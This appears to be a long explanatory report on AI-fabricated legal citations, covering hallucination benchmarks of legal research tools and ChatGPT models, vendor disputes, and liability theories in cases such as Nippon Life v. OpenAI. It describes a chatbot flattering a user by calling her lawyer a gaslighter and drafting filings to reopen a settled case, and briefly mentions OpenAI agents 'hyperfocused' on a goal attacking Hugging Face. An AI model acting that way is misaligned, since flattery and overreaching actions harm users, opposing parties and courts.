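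Researchers can measure an error rate, which court cases can't provide, by choosing the questions and marking every answer. The best-known early test was *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), by Matthew Dahl and colleagues. According to *Hallucinating Law*, a summary from Stanford's AI institute, they put more than 200,000 queries to each of three models, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. When asked what a court had decided in a case, the models gave false answers at least 75 per cent of the time.

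Legal Dive, a trade news site, reported the study's overall range as 69 to 88 per cent, while later researchers cite it as 58 to 82 per cent. Both ranges describe models from 2022 and 2023 that answered from memory. They help explain what happened to Schwartz, but they don't show how reliable today's models are.

The study also shows how hard it is to mark so many answers. For the questions about what a court had decided, the researchers compared two answers from the same model and counted a hallucination if they conflicted, so a model that gave the same false answer twice would pass. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson later checked 300 of those answers by hand for *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026). The original method had passed 115 of them, but only 42 were correct.

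### Testing the products that lawyers buy

By 2024, legal publishers were selling research tools that they said had largely solved the problem. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, had written that its tool CoCounsel "does not make up facts". These products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a database for relevant documents and passes them to a language model with the user's question. The model can then work from the text of a decision instead of what it learned in training.

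*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these products: LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI searches only Thomson Reuters's own practical guides for lawyers. For comparison, the study also tested GPT-4 without a database.

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not later pick only those the products answered badly. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. The answers to another 70 depended on the place or date, such as whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption that a good answer would correct.

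The researchers marked the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement of fact or law, or cited a source that did not support what it said. For example, an answer that correctly said the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage would count as a hallucination if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. An answer was incomplete if the product refused to respond, missed the point or gave no sources. A second marker graded 48 of the answers independently and agreed with the first on 85 per cent of them.

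| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI had a lower hallucination rate than Westlaw, 17 per cent against 33, mostly because it seldom gave a full answer. Among complete answers, about 46 per cent of its answers contained hallucinations, compared with 44 per cent for Westlaw and 21 per cent for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. Longer answers contain more claims, and a single false claim was enough for an answer to count as a hallucination.

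All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4. That comparison may be slightly unfair to GPT-4, because the researchers had told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". They did this to get definite answers with citations, like those of the legal products, but the instruction may also have made GPT-4 less likely to express uncertainty.

The products' errors differed from those in *Mata*. All ten examples that the researchers published from Westlaw concern real cases, statutes or rules. In several, the product gave the opposite of what the court had decided. In another, it gave an answer stating that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a federal question, which a state court cannot do. It also made up a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. A lawyer who checked only that the cited cases existed would have missed most of these errors.

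### The vendors' objections

The study's first version, in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used the wrong product for questions about cases and statutes, in a statement carried by Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) quoted a commentator who agreed, though he said he usually enjoyed criticising the legal publishers.

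This was a fair objection to the first version of the study, but Magesh and colleagues had asked three times for access to the Westlaw product, AI-Assisted Research, and Thomson Reuters had refused. The company gave them access after the study came out. They tested the product in late May, and it hallucinated about twice as often as the one they had tested first.

Thomson Reuters disputed Stanford's accuracy figure of 42 per cent. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, wrote that internal testing showed about 90 per cent accuracy, "based on how our customers use it".

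Both figures could be right. Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions and did not claim to estimate how often the products fail in everyday use. Lawyers may ask many easier questions, and the company may have marked incomplete answers more generously. But only the companies know what their customers ask, so an outsider cannot check the 90 per cent figure without seeing the questions and how the company marked the answers. Even on that figure, about one answer in ten was not accurate. Earlier that year, a Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

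LexisNexis had less reason to object to the study. It published a post, *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, emphasizing its lead over a Thomson Reuters product. In the post, the company wrote that it promised "not perfection" but that every linked citation would be free of hallucination, meaning that the links lead to real legal documents. The researchers had already pointed out that a tool could keep such a promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question.

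In August 2024, Dahn proposed in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* that people replace the word "hallucination" with "errors" or "inaccuracies", because many understand a hallucination to be a pure invention. He also wanted people to consider how much harm an error does and how useful an answer can be despite it. He had a point about the word, since a reader who sees that Westlaw "hallucinated" a third of the time may imagine that a third of its answers cited invented cases, which the study did not find. But the distinction gives lawyers little protection in court. Howe's brief in *Farris* cited real decisions, and the court still removed him from the appeal and denied him payment.

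### How do newer models do?

Liu and colleagues at Princeton tested whether newer chatbots invent fewer cases. They collected filings that contained AI fabrications and worked out what prompts might have produced them. One prompt asks for an objection to a judge's recommendation that a woman pay court fees she says she cannot afford. They gave 92 such prompts to eight ChatGPT models, dating from late 2023 to late 2025. Each had been the default for free users, so self-represented litigants probably used them a great deal.

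The models produced more than 8,000 case citations. The researchers checked them in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if the name and the page number belonged to different cases.

About 25 per cent of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23 per cent for the best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1, the newest model tested. This increase was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

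For most of this period, the number of court decisions rose while the measured fabrication rate fell. American courts issued 11 decisions about false AI material in 2023 and 524 in 2025, while the rate fell by about three-quarters, even using the worse result for GPT-5.1. Judging reliability by the number of cases would therefore have made ChatGPT seem almost 50 times worse.

Even a low error rate per citation can create a large risk of error in a brief. If errors are independent, the chance that a brief with ten citations contains at least one false one is 12 per cent at the GPT-4o rate, 49 per cent at the GPT-5.1 rate and 94 per cent at the GPT-3.5 rate. The newer models also put more citations into each document, which raises the risk.

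GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, which were easier to get right because they must have appeared often in its training data. These cases had a median of over 500 later citations. GPT-4o cited less famous cases, with a median as low as 105, and still made far fewer errors. The improvement was therefore probably greater than it appears from the two percentages.

The prompts came from tasks that AI had already failed, so they may be harder than what people usually ask. Paid models or different search settings could also give different results, and newer models are now available. But the study is good evidence that a new model won't necessarily invent fewer cases than the one before.

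Two other tests from 2026 gave very different results. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, 2026) tested whether 21 models could supply or complete citations from real judicial opinions without looking anything up. Even the best scored below 7 out of 100. On the tasks that relied most on recall, 20 of the 21 gave a specific but wrong or largely wrong answer more than 94 per cent of the time.

This is consistent with the Princeton results, because a model that drafts a brief can choose cases it knows well, while Chen's models had to find particular ones. A wrong answer in her test could also be a real case other than the one she wanted. The danger for a user is greatest when a request resembles her test, as when a lawyer asks for a decision on a narrow point and will not accept a more general one.

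The other test, *NitiBench+* (2026), put legal questions to 33 models and checked whether the sections of Thai law they cited from memory existed. The 13 proprietary models and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek invented almost none. Some small models that anyone can download did much worse. One of them, Qwen3-8B, invented 19.2 per cent of the sections it cited. Extra legal training reduced another model's rate only from 14.9 to 11.1 per cent.

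The Thai results are the most encouraging for the leading models, but they may not apply to American case law. A country has far fewer statutes than the United States has court decisions, and the important statutes appear often in training data. The results do show that the choice of model matters a great deal, but most court orders don't name the model.

The result also depends on the database used to check the citations, because a real case missing from it looks invented. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same model answers against different collections of decisions, and the reported hallucination rate depended on how complete the collection was. The Thai researchers avoided this problem by leaving out any citation they could not classify as real or invented using their collection.

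None of these three tests covers Lexis+ AI, CoCounsel or Westlaw's AI tools. For those products, lawyers and judges still cite the Stanford figures. In June 2026, the UNC Law Library wrote in the present tense that such systems hallucinate at rates of 17 to 33 per cent, and dated the study to 2025. *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) was published in a journal that year, but its tests ran between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version of its product soon afterwards. The study also did not test CoCounsel's document drafting, so its findings do not show how often the program in *Farris* invents quotations.

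Legal products continued to fail after 2024. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author had taken legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Like the earlier cases, this one doesn't show how often such tools fail, because the total number of uses is unknown.

### From invented cases to false quotations

Judge Elrod observed in *Fletcher* that false quotations from real cases now often replace entirely fake cases. A program that makes this newer error has cited a case that exists, but the quotation is still false, so the change is at most partial progress.

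However, 47 of the 50 decisions that Charlotin listed for those two weeks in January 2026 still involved at least one invented case. Only ten involved a false quotation, and seven of those also involved an invented case. Lawyers were no more likely than self-represented litigants to have filed a false quotation. The sample is small, and courts may overlook many false quotations, but it does not suggest that false quotations had largely replaced invented cases.

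If false quotations have become more common in court decisions, better models are one possible reason. A program that can search a legal database is more likely to cite a real case, but it may still misquote or misread that case, as the Westlaw examples show. The same change could also happen without better models if lawyers started checking that each case exists but not comparing the quotations, or if judges started reading more closely.

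Software that checks citations could have the same effect. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old appeal briefs and asked AI systems to find them. GPT-5, with access to search tools, found every nonexistent case, 95 per cent of the altered quotations, 83 per cent of the misstated holdings and 53 per cent of the wrong page references. Claude Opus 4.8, in a different setup, found 94 per cent of the nonexistent cases but only 72 per cent of the altered quotations. Lawyers who ran their drafts through such a checker would catch most of the invented cases but leave more of the subtler errors for judges to find.

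These systems also raised many false alarms. Fewer than half of the passages that GPT-5 flagged contained a real error. Some of the false alarms were about real cases that were missing from CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about two-thirds of those cases.

We can also infer little about the total number of errors from a growing share of false quotations. To use made-up numbers again, suppose a model used to produce ten invented cases and ten false quotations in every thousand citations. If it now produces one invented case and ten false quotations, it has nearly halved its errors. If it produces one invented case and 30 false quotations, it makes over 50 per cent more errors than before. In both situations, false quotations would rise from half of the errors to more than 90 per cent, and a judge might notice the same trend.

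False quotations are also harder to attribute to AI than invented cases are. People rarely invented whole cases before chatbots, although Liu and colleagues found an example from 2009, so a judge who finds an invented case can be fairly confident that a program wrote it. Misquotation was more common. The appeal briefs in Liu and colleagues' test all dated from before 2022, and several contained small mistakes that the lawyers had made themselves, such as "jurisdiction over all" for "jurisdiction of all".

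False quotations from real cases are harder for readers to detect than invented cases. A search for an invented case finds nothing, which is a clear warning, but a misquoted case is a real decision by the right court, often on the right subject, so the reader has to go through it to discover that the quoted sentence is missing. Researchers have started to build tests for this problem, such as *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a benchmark of confident legal claims paired with citations that may not support them.

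Tests of newer models do not yet show whether false quotations are becoming rarer. The Princeton comparison of ChatGPT models counted only cases that did not exist or had the wrong name, and the Thai test counted only laws and sections that did not exist. Neither would have counted the three quotations that Howe filed in *Farris* as errors.

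## Can the company that made the software be held liable?

Rule 11 does not apply to the company whose program produced a false citation, but it does not prevent a separate lawsuit against that company. The plaintiff would have to show that the company owed them a duty, broke it, and caused a loss that the law compensates. By early December 2026, no American court was known to have ordered a developer or legal AI vendor to pay for a fabricated citation. In the closest case, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, an insurer wants OpenAI to pay the cost of dozens of court filings, but it identifies an invented decision in only one of them.

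### Four possible plaintiffs

The sanctioned lawyer has clearly lost the amount of the fine, but has usually accepted terms that would let them recover little of it. OpenAI's standard terms for American consumers tell users to check what ChatGPT writes, send most disputes to private arbitration, and cap the company's liability at $100 or what the user paid over the previous year, whichever is greater. Someone with a free account could therefore recover at most $100 of a $5,000 fine. The lawyer's own fault is another obstacle, because a judge has already found that they did not check the citations. In Texas, a person who bears more than half of the responsibility for a loss cannot recover damages for it in tort, the law of wrongs other than broken contracts. A second judge might also refuse to let a lawyer pass on a fine meant to deter that lawyer.

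The client usually has not agreed to the software company's terms, so the cap may not apply. But a client has to prove that the false citation changed the result, which would also have been hard for Roberto Mata to prove in a malpractice claim. Farris's lawyer filed false quotations from CoCounsel, but Farris got a new lawyer and new briefs, so his main loss so far has been time.

The economic loss rule would be an obstacle even for a client who lost a winnable case. American courts readily award tort damages for injuries and damaged property, but much less readily for purely financial losses. They generally leave those losses to contracts, in which the parties can decide who bears which risk. One exception covers businesses that carelessly supply false information to guide others in their business. That exception requires justifiable reliance on the information, and a lawyer with a duty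 to read every cited case would struggle to justify relying on the software instead.

The opposing party spends money exposing the fake cases and normally recovers it from whoever filed them, as in *Flycatcher*. That remedy is worth little when the filer has no lawyer and no money. The software company may then be the only defendant that could pay, but it has no contract with the opposing party, and the economic loss rule is again an obstacle.

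A regulator avoids most of these difficulties because it hasn't signed the terms of service and usually doesn't need to have lost anything. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, accused DoNotPay of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay settled for $193,000 and agreed not to make such claims without evidence. State attorneys general can bring similar cases. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes eight suits of 14 October 2026 that accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe although its design put children and other vulnerable people in danger. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the accusations resemble those the states had recently settled with Meta.

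Those suits are about safety, not legal research, but a state could use the same approach against a vendor that advertised "hallucination-free" citations. The state would compare the advertisement with the product's performance and would not need a sanctioned lawyer to come forward. The main doubt is whether the state's law protects law firms, since some consumer statutes do not cover business customers.

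### The settled disability claim

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance through her employer. The insurer, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, approved her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in 2019 but stopped paying in November 2021, and she sued. They settled in January 2024. Nippon paid her, she gave up all claims about the policy, and the court dismissed the case "with prejudice", which meant she could not bring it again.

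Nippon Life (2026) described what followed in a complaint of 4 March 2026, but no court has yet tested its account. In January 2025 Dela Torre told her lawyer that she thought the settlement rested on errors, and he replied that she could not reopen the case. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT said he was. She dismissed her lawyers and filed a motion, drafted by ChatGPT, to reopen the case. The judge denied it in February, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". She then added Nippon to another lawsuit she had just started. Nippon attributes 30 further filings in the old case and nearly 60 in the new one to ChatGPT, and puts its own costs at about $300,000.

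One of the filings, from April 2025, cited *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.* as a 2013 decision in which a federal court in South Carolina refused to send a dispute over employee benefits to arbitration. No such decision exists, and the volume and page number in the citation belong to a Tennessee case about overtime pay. When Nippon asked ChatGPT about *Carr v. Gateway*, the program summarised the case and gave the same volume, page and year. This suggests that the citation came from ChatGPT, though Nippon had supplied the name and did not identify the model version.

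There is a real case called *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 2011. It was also about an arbitration clause. It appears in volume 944 of one series of law reports, and Dela Torre cited volume 944 of another, the Federal Supplement, so ChatGPT may have garbled a real case instead of inventing one.

Only three of the complaint's 127 paragraphs discuss the false citation, and Nippon does not link any particular part of its costs to that citation. Nippon would have much the same case if every citation had been accurate, because its main allegation is that ChatGPT helped someone relitigate a dispute she had settled.

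The first of Nippon's three claims is that OpenAI interfered with a contract. To prove this, Nippon must show that OpenAI knew of the settlement and intentionally persuaded Dela Torre to break it. Nippon relies on *MDY v. Blizzard*, a 2010 appeals decision about software that played World of Warcraft for its users. The comparison is weak because the game's terms forbade such software and the software's maker knew that, whereas ChatGPT has many uses besides drafting motions, such as writing letters, recipes and computer code.

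Nippon also accuses OpenAI of helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process by using court procedures to harass the company. In National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026), the law firm Epstein Becker Green suggests that this claim requires only that OpenAI's system "foreseeably produced meritless filings". But Nippon's own summary of the law extends liability to people who "knowingly participated" in the abuse, advised it or consented to it, which is harder to prove than foreseeability.

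The remaining claim is that OpenAI practised law without a licence. Nippon, which did not sue Dela Torre, wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages (meant to punish a defendant rather than cover a loss). It also wants an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

### Tool, person or company?

OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the suit. It called ChatGPT "a helpful tool and research aid" and argued that the program "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill to apply, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. It also said that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, and that the judges in her own cases could decide whether her arguments were proper.

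*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) accuses OpenAI of describing ChatGPT in whatever way suits the company. OpenAI praises ChatGPT for widening access to justice, then describes it as a predictor of likely words that cannot know about a settlement or intend to undermine one. Both descriptions can be true, since a pocket calculator is also useful and has no intentions. But neither settles whether OpenAI, whose employees can know and intend things, is responsible for what it built.

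Nippon concentrated on that gap in its reply. It argued that the defendant was OpenAI, that "under traditional products liability doctrine" a company is responsible for its tool, and that OpenAI had shown its intent by how it trained the model. It also alleged that OpenAI knew of Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. But Nippon's complaint describes this monitoring in general terms and does not allege that any employee read her chats. It also contains no product liability claim, although Nippon relied on that doctrine in its reply.

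The two sides also disagree about whether software can have intentions. Nippon cited legal scholars who find that AI agents persist, adapt and plan, as people with intentions do. OpenAI replied that persistence is not enough and that the test is whether the program desired the result. Nippon then filed OpenAI's report on its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had described the agents there as "hyperfocused" on a goal. That wording is awkward for OpenAI, but it is poor evidence about what an earlier chatbot did in early 2025 when a user asked it to draft a motion.

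Kalish reported on 9 October 2026 that the case was pending. No ruling on OpenAI's motion had been reported by early December.

### Practising law without a licence

Every American state allows only licensed lawyers to practise law, except that people may represent themselves. Kalish writes that if a friend without a licence had given Dela Torre the same help that ChatGPT did, the violation would be "open-and-shut". In *GPT, Esquire*, Pierga (2026) reaches a similar view using *Togstad*, a Minnesota case in which the court asked whether a reasonable person would rely on the advice they received. But *Togstad* was about when a licensed lawyer takes on a client, so it does not settle who counts as practising law.

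The wording of the Illinois statute is a problem for Nippon. Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on Trial* points out that the statute refers to an unlicensed "person", which ChatGPT is not, so the court must decide whether it applies to OpenAI as the company that runs ChatGPT. Another Illinois statute, from 1917, forbids corporations from providing legal services. Kalish considers it the obvious fit, but Nippon did not use it.

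The purpose of these laws also fits Nippon's claim poorly. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court said the licensing rule protected the person represented from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders", but Nippon is invoking it as that person's opponent. The order Nippon wants would also deprive other people of help. About half of new federal appeals in 2025 came from people without lawyers, according to Pierga, and Kalish cites two studies that detected AI writing in more than 18 per cent of filings by self-represented litigants.

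Eran Kahana, in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, thinks the licensing claim raises the wrong question. He would ask whether OpenAI designed a system that could give users tailored legal conclusions when it could have built one that refused. He also wants the system to show users which facts it lacks, such as the state of the case, and an outside body to vet it before release. He says the failure in *Nippon* "was not a hallucination problem", and concedes that no court has yet applied product liability to generative AI in this context.

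Kahana's account of the evidence needs two corrections. He writes that, according to the complaint, Dela Torre trusted ChatGPT because OpenAI advertised its bar exam result. Nippon's complaint mentions the score only when saying that ChatGPT has no licence. Kahana also dates the ban on tailored legal advice in OpenAI's terms to October 2024, as Epstein Becker Green does, but the complaint dates it to 29 October 2025.

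The date matters because Dela Torre started using ChatGPT for her case in January 2025. If the ban was already in force, OpenAI can argue that she ignored it. If it came later, Nippon can present it as a belated admission of the risk, though federal evidence rules generally forbid using a later precaution to prove earlier fault. OpenAI's March 2023 usage policies also give reason to doubt Nippon's claim that nothing restricted such use before then, since they prohibited tailored legal advice without review by a qualified person.

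### When a warning protected the developer

*Walters v. OpenAI* is the main American ruling so far on whether warnings protect a developer from liability for false output. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit involving a gun rights group. ChatGPT wrote that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the group. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl soon found that the accusation was false and did not publish it.

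Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. The case moved to federal court, where OpenAI (2023) asked the judge to dismiss it. It then returned to state court, where OpenAI argued that it had been "consistently open about the limitations" of its technology. The state judge let the case continue at first, but on 19 May 2025 she ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him that it could be wrong and he had the real complaint to compare it with. She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, since the company had warned users about errors and worked to reduce them. She reasoned that holding a company liable merely for releasing a system it knew could make mistakes would impose liability without fault (strict liability), which defamation law does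 not allow. Walters had also suffered no loss, because the only person who read the accusation did not believe it.

The decision helps OpenAI, but it is one trial judge's ruling and does not bind other courts. Riehl, unlike most lawyers in the sanctions cases, checked the output, so the judge did not have to decide what happens when a user believes it and loses money as a result. Defamation also depends on how a reader would understand a statement, and a company that promises hallucination-free citations would find it hard to argue that its customers should not have taken them as fact.

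### Is an AI application a product?

Product liability would help a plaintiff who cannot prove carelessness, because in many states the maker of a defective product is liable even if it took care. But these rules were developed for physical goods, so it has long been unclear whether they cover software. If a court treats an AI system as a service, the plaintiff must show that the provider failed to meet some standard of care. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* suggests that courts may eventually ask whether AI providers exercised a professional level of care.

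Plaintiffs cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies* more than any other decision for treating an AI application as a product. Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had spent months talking to invented characters on the company's app, Character.AI. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reproduces the company's first defence, which was that the First Amendment forbids holding media and technology companies liable for allegedly harmful speech.

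In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss most of the claims. She treated the app as a product where the alleged defects, such as the missing age checks, lay in the "app rather than ideas or expressions within the app". On free speech, she said only that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. AI Standard of Care's *AI Product Liability*, a website on the subject, therefore goes too far when it calls the ruling a fundamental shift and says the free speech defence failed. The judge also had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death. The parties settled in January 2026, before any trial or appeal could resolve those questions.

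Her distinction between the app and its content is awkward to apply to fabricated citations. *Varghese*, the fake decision ChatGPT produced in *Mata*, looks like content, so a plaintiff would have to describe the defect as a missing feature, such as a step that looks up each case before displaying it. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) observe in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* that courts first applied terms such as "product", "defect" and "design choices" to social media and are now working out what they mean in AI cases.

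*Garcia* also involved a death, which tort law compensates. The same is true of the suit described in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026). The parents allege that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's medication. A win for them would help lawyers with the licensing argument or the product argument, but not with the economic loss rule.

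### A proposal to make legal AI vendors pay

*When the Tool Breaks* (Austin Litle, Morris and Das, 2026) makes the most direct proposal for vendor liability. It starts from *Farris*, in which the lawyer lost his fee, his client lost his lawyer, and nobody brought a claim against Thomson Reuters. It proposes strict liability for vendors that choose a generative model for high-stakes legal research when a feasible alternative would produce no fabrications. It calls this the Architectural Defect Doctrine and predicts that a plaintiff will win a case like *Farris* within five years.

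**The tool is a product.** Besides *Garcia*, Austin Litle and colleagues rely on a series of cases about Jeppesen, a company that turned government data into charts for pilots. After fatal crashes, courts held that the charts were products because the company mass-produced them and professionals relied on them. An article in Lawfare is similarly optimistic, arguing that product liability has always adapted to technologies that created new risks.

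In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished the cases on aeronautical charts because charts are technical tools, like a compass, and added that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product. A legal research program such as CoCounsel is used much like a chart, but it writes a new answer for each customer, whereas every pilot bought the same chart. A court could reasonably decide either way. The economic loss rule is a bigger obstacle. The chart cases involved crashes, while a lawyer trying to recover a fee or a fine has lost only money, and the rule would normally bar a strict liability claim for that loss even if CoCounsel is a product.

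A plaintiff could argue that the software's design is defective. Under the usual American test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product unreasonably unsafe. Whether there is an alternative that never fabricates depends on the kind of fabrication.

Software can nearly eliminate invented cases by taking every citation directly from a database record and refusing to display one that has no matching record. Ordinary software can also compare each quoted sentence with the text of the decision, character by character, and block it if they differ. That check should have caught the three false quotations in *Farris*. It would sometimes block genuine quotations because of a missing decision or a scanning error, but the user could look those up.

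A simple comparison of text can't detect a misstated holding. The brief in *Farris*, for example, also claimed that a court had reversed a sentence it had upheld. Even the AI checkers that Liu and colleagues tested missed some of these errors and raised many false alarms. Only a product that displays decisions and writes nothing about them is certain to avoid the problem, as Westlaw and LexisNexis did before generative AI. A vendor would reply that a search engine is a different product, not a safer version of the same one. The proposal is therefore much stronger if it covers false cases and quotations but not errors of interpretation.

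The second theory is **breach of express warranty**. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of sales rules that nearly every state has adopted, a seller's factual claim about goods can become a binding promise. Austin Litle and colleagues argue that a vendor who advertises reliability cannot cancel that promise with a disclaimer in its terms of service. This theory is probably the lawyer's best option, because contract law does compensate financial loss.

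A warranty claim also depends heavily on the exact promise and contract. LexisNexis's narrow promise about linked citations, for example, would not cover a real case that the program misdescribed. The code's sales rules apply to goods, and an online subscription may be a service. The code's limit on disclaimers is subject to a rule about written contracts, so a clause that makes the document the entire agreement may exclude earlier advertisements. Even if a warranty is valid, the customer may get only a refund if the contract rules out further damages. Clients and opposing parties would find it even harder to bring a warranty claim because they didn't buy the software.

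**The vendor failed to warn.** The three argue that a vendor has not given an adequate warning if it knows how often its product hallucinates and still markets it as reliable. A general notice may not be enough. Drug & Device Law Blog's *AI Enters the Exam Room* (2026) predicts that patients will argue a health tool's "not intended for diagnosis" notice is inadequate if the tool's design invites people to use it for diagnosis. Similarly, a lawyer learns much less from a notice that "AI can make mistakes" than from a measured error rate for drafting briefs.

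Causation is the weak point because the lawyer must show that a better warning would have changed what they did. Copeland, whose AI outline led to the false citations in *Lacey*, had read his bar's guidance on AI and knew that he had to double-check. Courts also tend not to require warnings about dangers that users already know, and judges have been saying for years that lawyers know about fabricated citations. A vendor could cite Elrod's remark that ignorance is no longer an excuse. A self-represented litigant could make a better case, but would probably have used a general chatbot, whose maker may have promised less.

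Vendors might also use a defence from drug cases, in which a manufacturer can often meet its duty by warning the doctor instead of the patient. The lawyer would take the doctor's place. According to the article, this defence fails if the vendor's marketing led the lawyer to underestimate the risk. That seems right in principle, but someone would have to prove that the marketing had this effect on a particular lawyer.

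**The lawyer's mistake reduces the damages but does not cancel them.** This premise comes from *Daly v. General Motors*, a 1978 California case in which the court allowed juries to reduce a product liability award in proportion to the injured person's own fault. A vendor would instead call the lawyer's failure to check a superseding cause, meaning a later event so important that it relieves the vendor of responsibility.

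Austin Litle and colleagues have the better argument about that label. A later mistake does not normally excuse the maker if the maker should have expected it, and the vendor of a time-saving tool can expect some customers to skip the checking. But even if the vendor shares the fault, the lawyer may recover little, because a jury may put most of the blame on a professional who signed a brief without reading the cases. In Texas, a lawyer more than half at fault would recover nothing. A finding that the lawyer acted in bad faith would make recovery even less likely. An innocent client, however, would not bear the lawyer's fault in the same way.

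### Would new legislation cover this loss?

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence, can presume a defect in some technically complex cases, and must disregard contract terms that exclude liability. American law mostly does not give claimants this help.

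The directive would still rarely help with a false citation. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. According to the directive's recitals (its official explanatory notes), purely financial loss does not trigger liability under it. A fine, a legal bill or a lost claim for money would therefore not be covered unless it came with one of the listed harms. The recitals also exclude information from the definition of a product, so a developer could argue that a false sentence about a case is information, not faulty software. National contract and negligence law may still provide a remedy. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

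UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes the AI LEAD Act, a proposal before the US Congress that would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law. That would remove the argument over *Garcia*, but a sanctioned lawyer would still have to prove a defect and explain why they had not checked the citations.

As introduced in 2025, New York bill S7263 would bar a company from letting its chatbot give legal, medical or other professional advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it. People harmed by the advice could sue for their actual losses, and the company could not avoid liability merely by telling users that they were talking to a chatbot. The bill was before the state Senate in early 2026 and will lapse when the legislature's two-year term ends that December unless it becomes law first.

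The New York bill would come closer than the European directive to covering a litigant's financial loss, and it deals directly with disclaimers. But it would base the company's liability on the kind of advice given, not on whether the program checked its citations. The safest way for a developer to comply would be to make its chatbot refuse legal questions, which would reduce false citations without making the model more truthful.

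## Who bears the cost of a false citation, and what incentive does that leave developers?

No known American case has made a developer pay for a fabricated citation, so the people involved in the lawsuit bear nearly all of the cost. A sanction can shift some of that cost from one of them to another. A fine can also add to it, because it punishes the lawyer without repaying whoever lost time or money.

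| Who | What they lose | What a sanction changes |
|---|---|---|
| The person who filed it | Time, reputation, sometimes a fee | Adds a fine or the other side's legal fees |
| The client | Time and good arguments, sometimes the case | Usually nothing, and it can make the loss worse |
| The opposing party | The cost of exposing the citation | Moves that cost to the filer, if the judge awards fees and the filer can pay |
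| The court and others waiting for it | Working hours | Does not restore the hours |
| The developer | Possibly some customers | Nothing directly |

Repayment is uncommon because most American decisions order no payment, and some of the payments ordered are fines, which do not go to the opponent. Even in *Flycatcher*, the attorney who exposed the fake cases did not recover the full fees.

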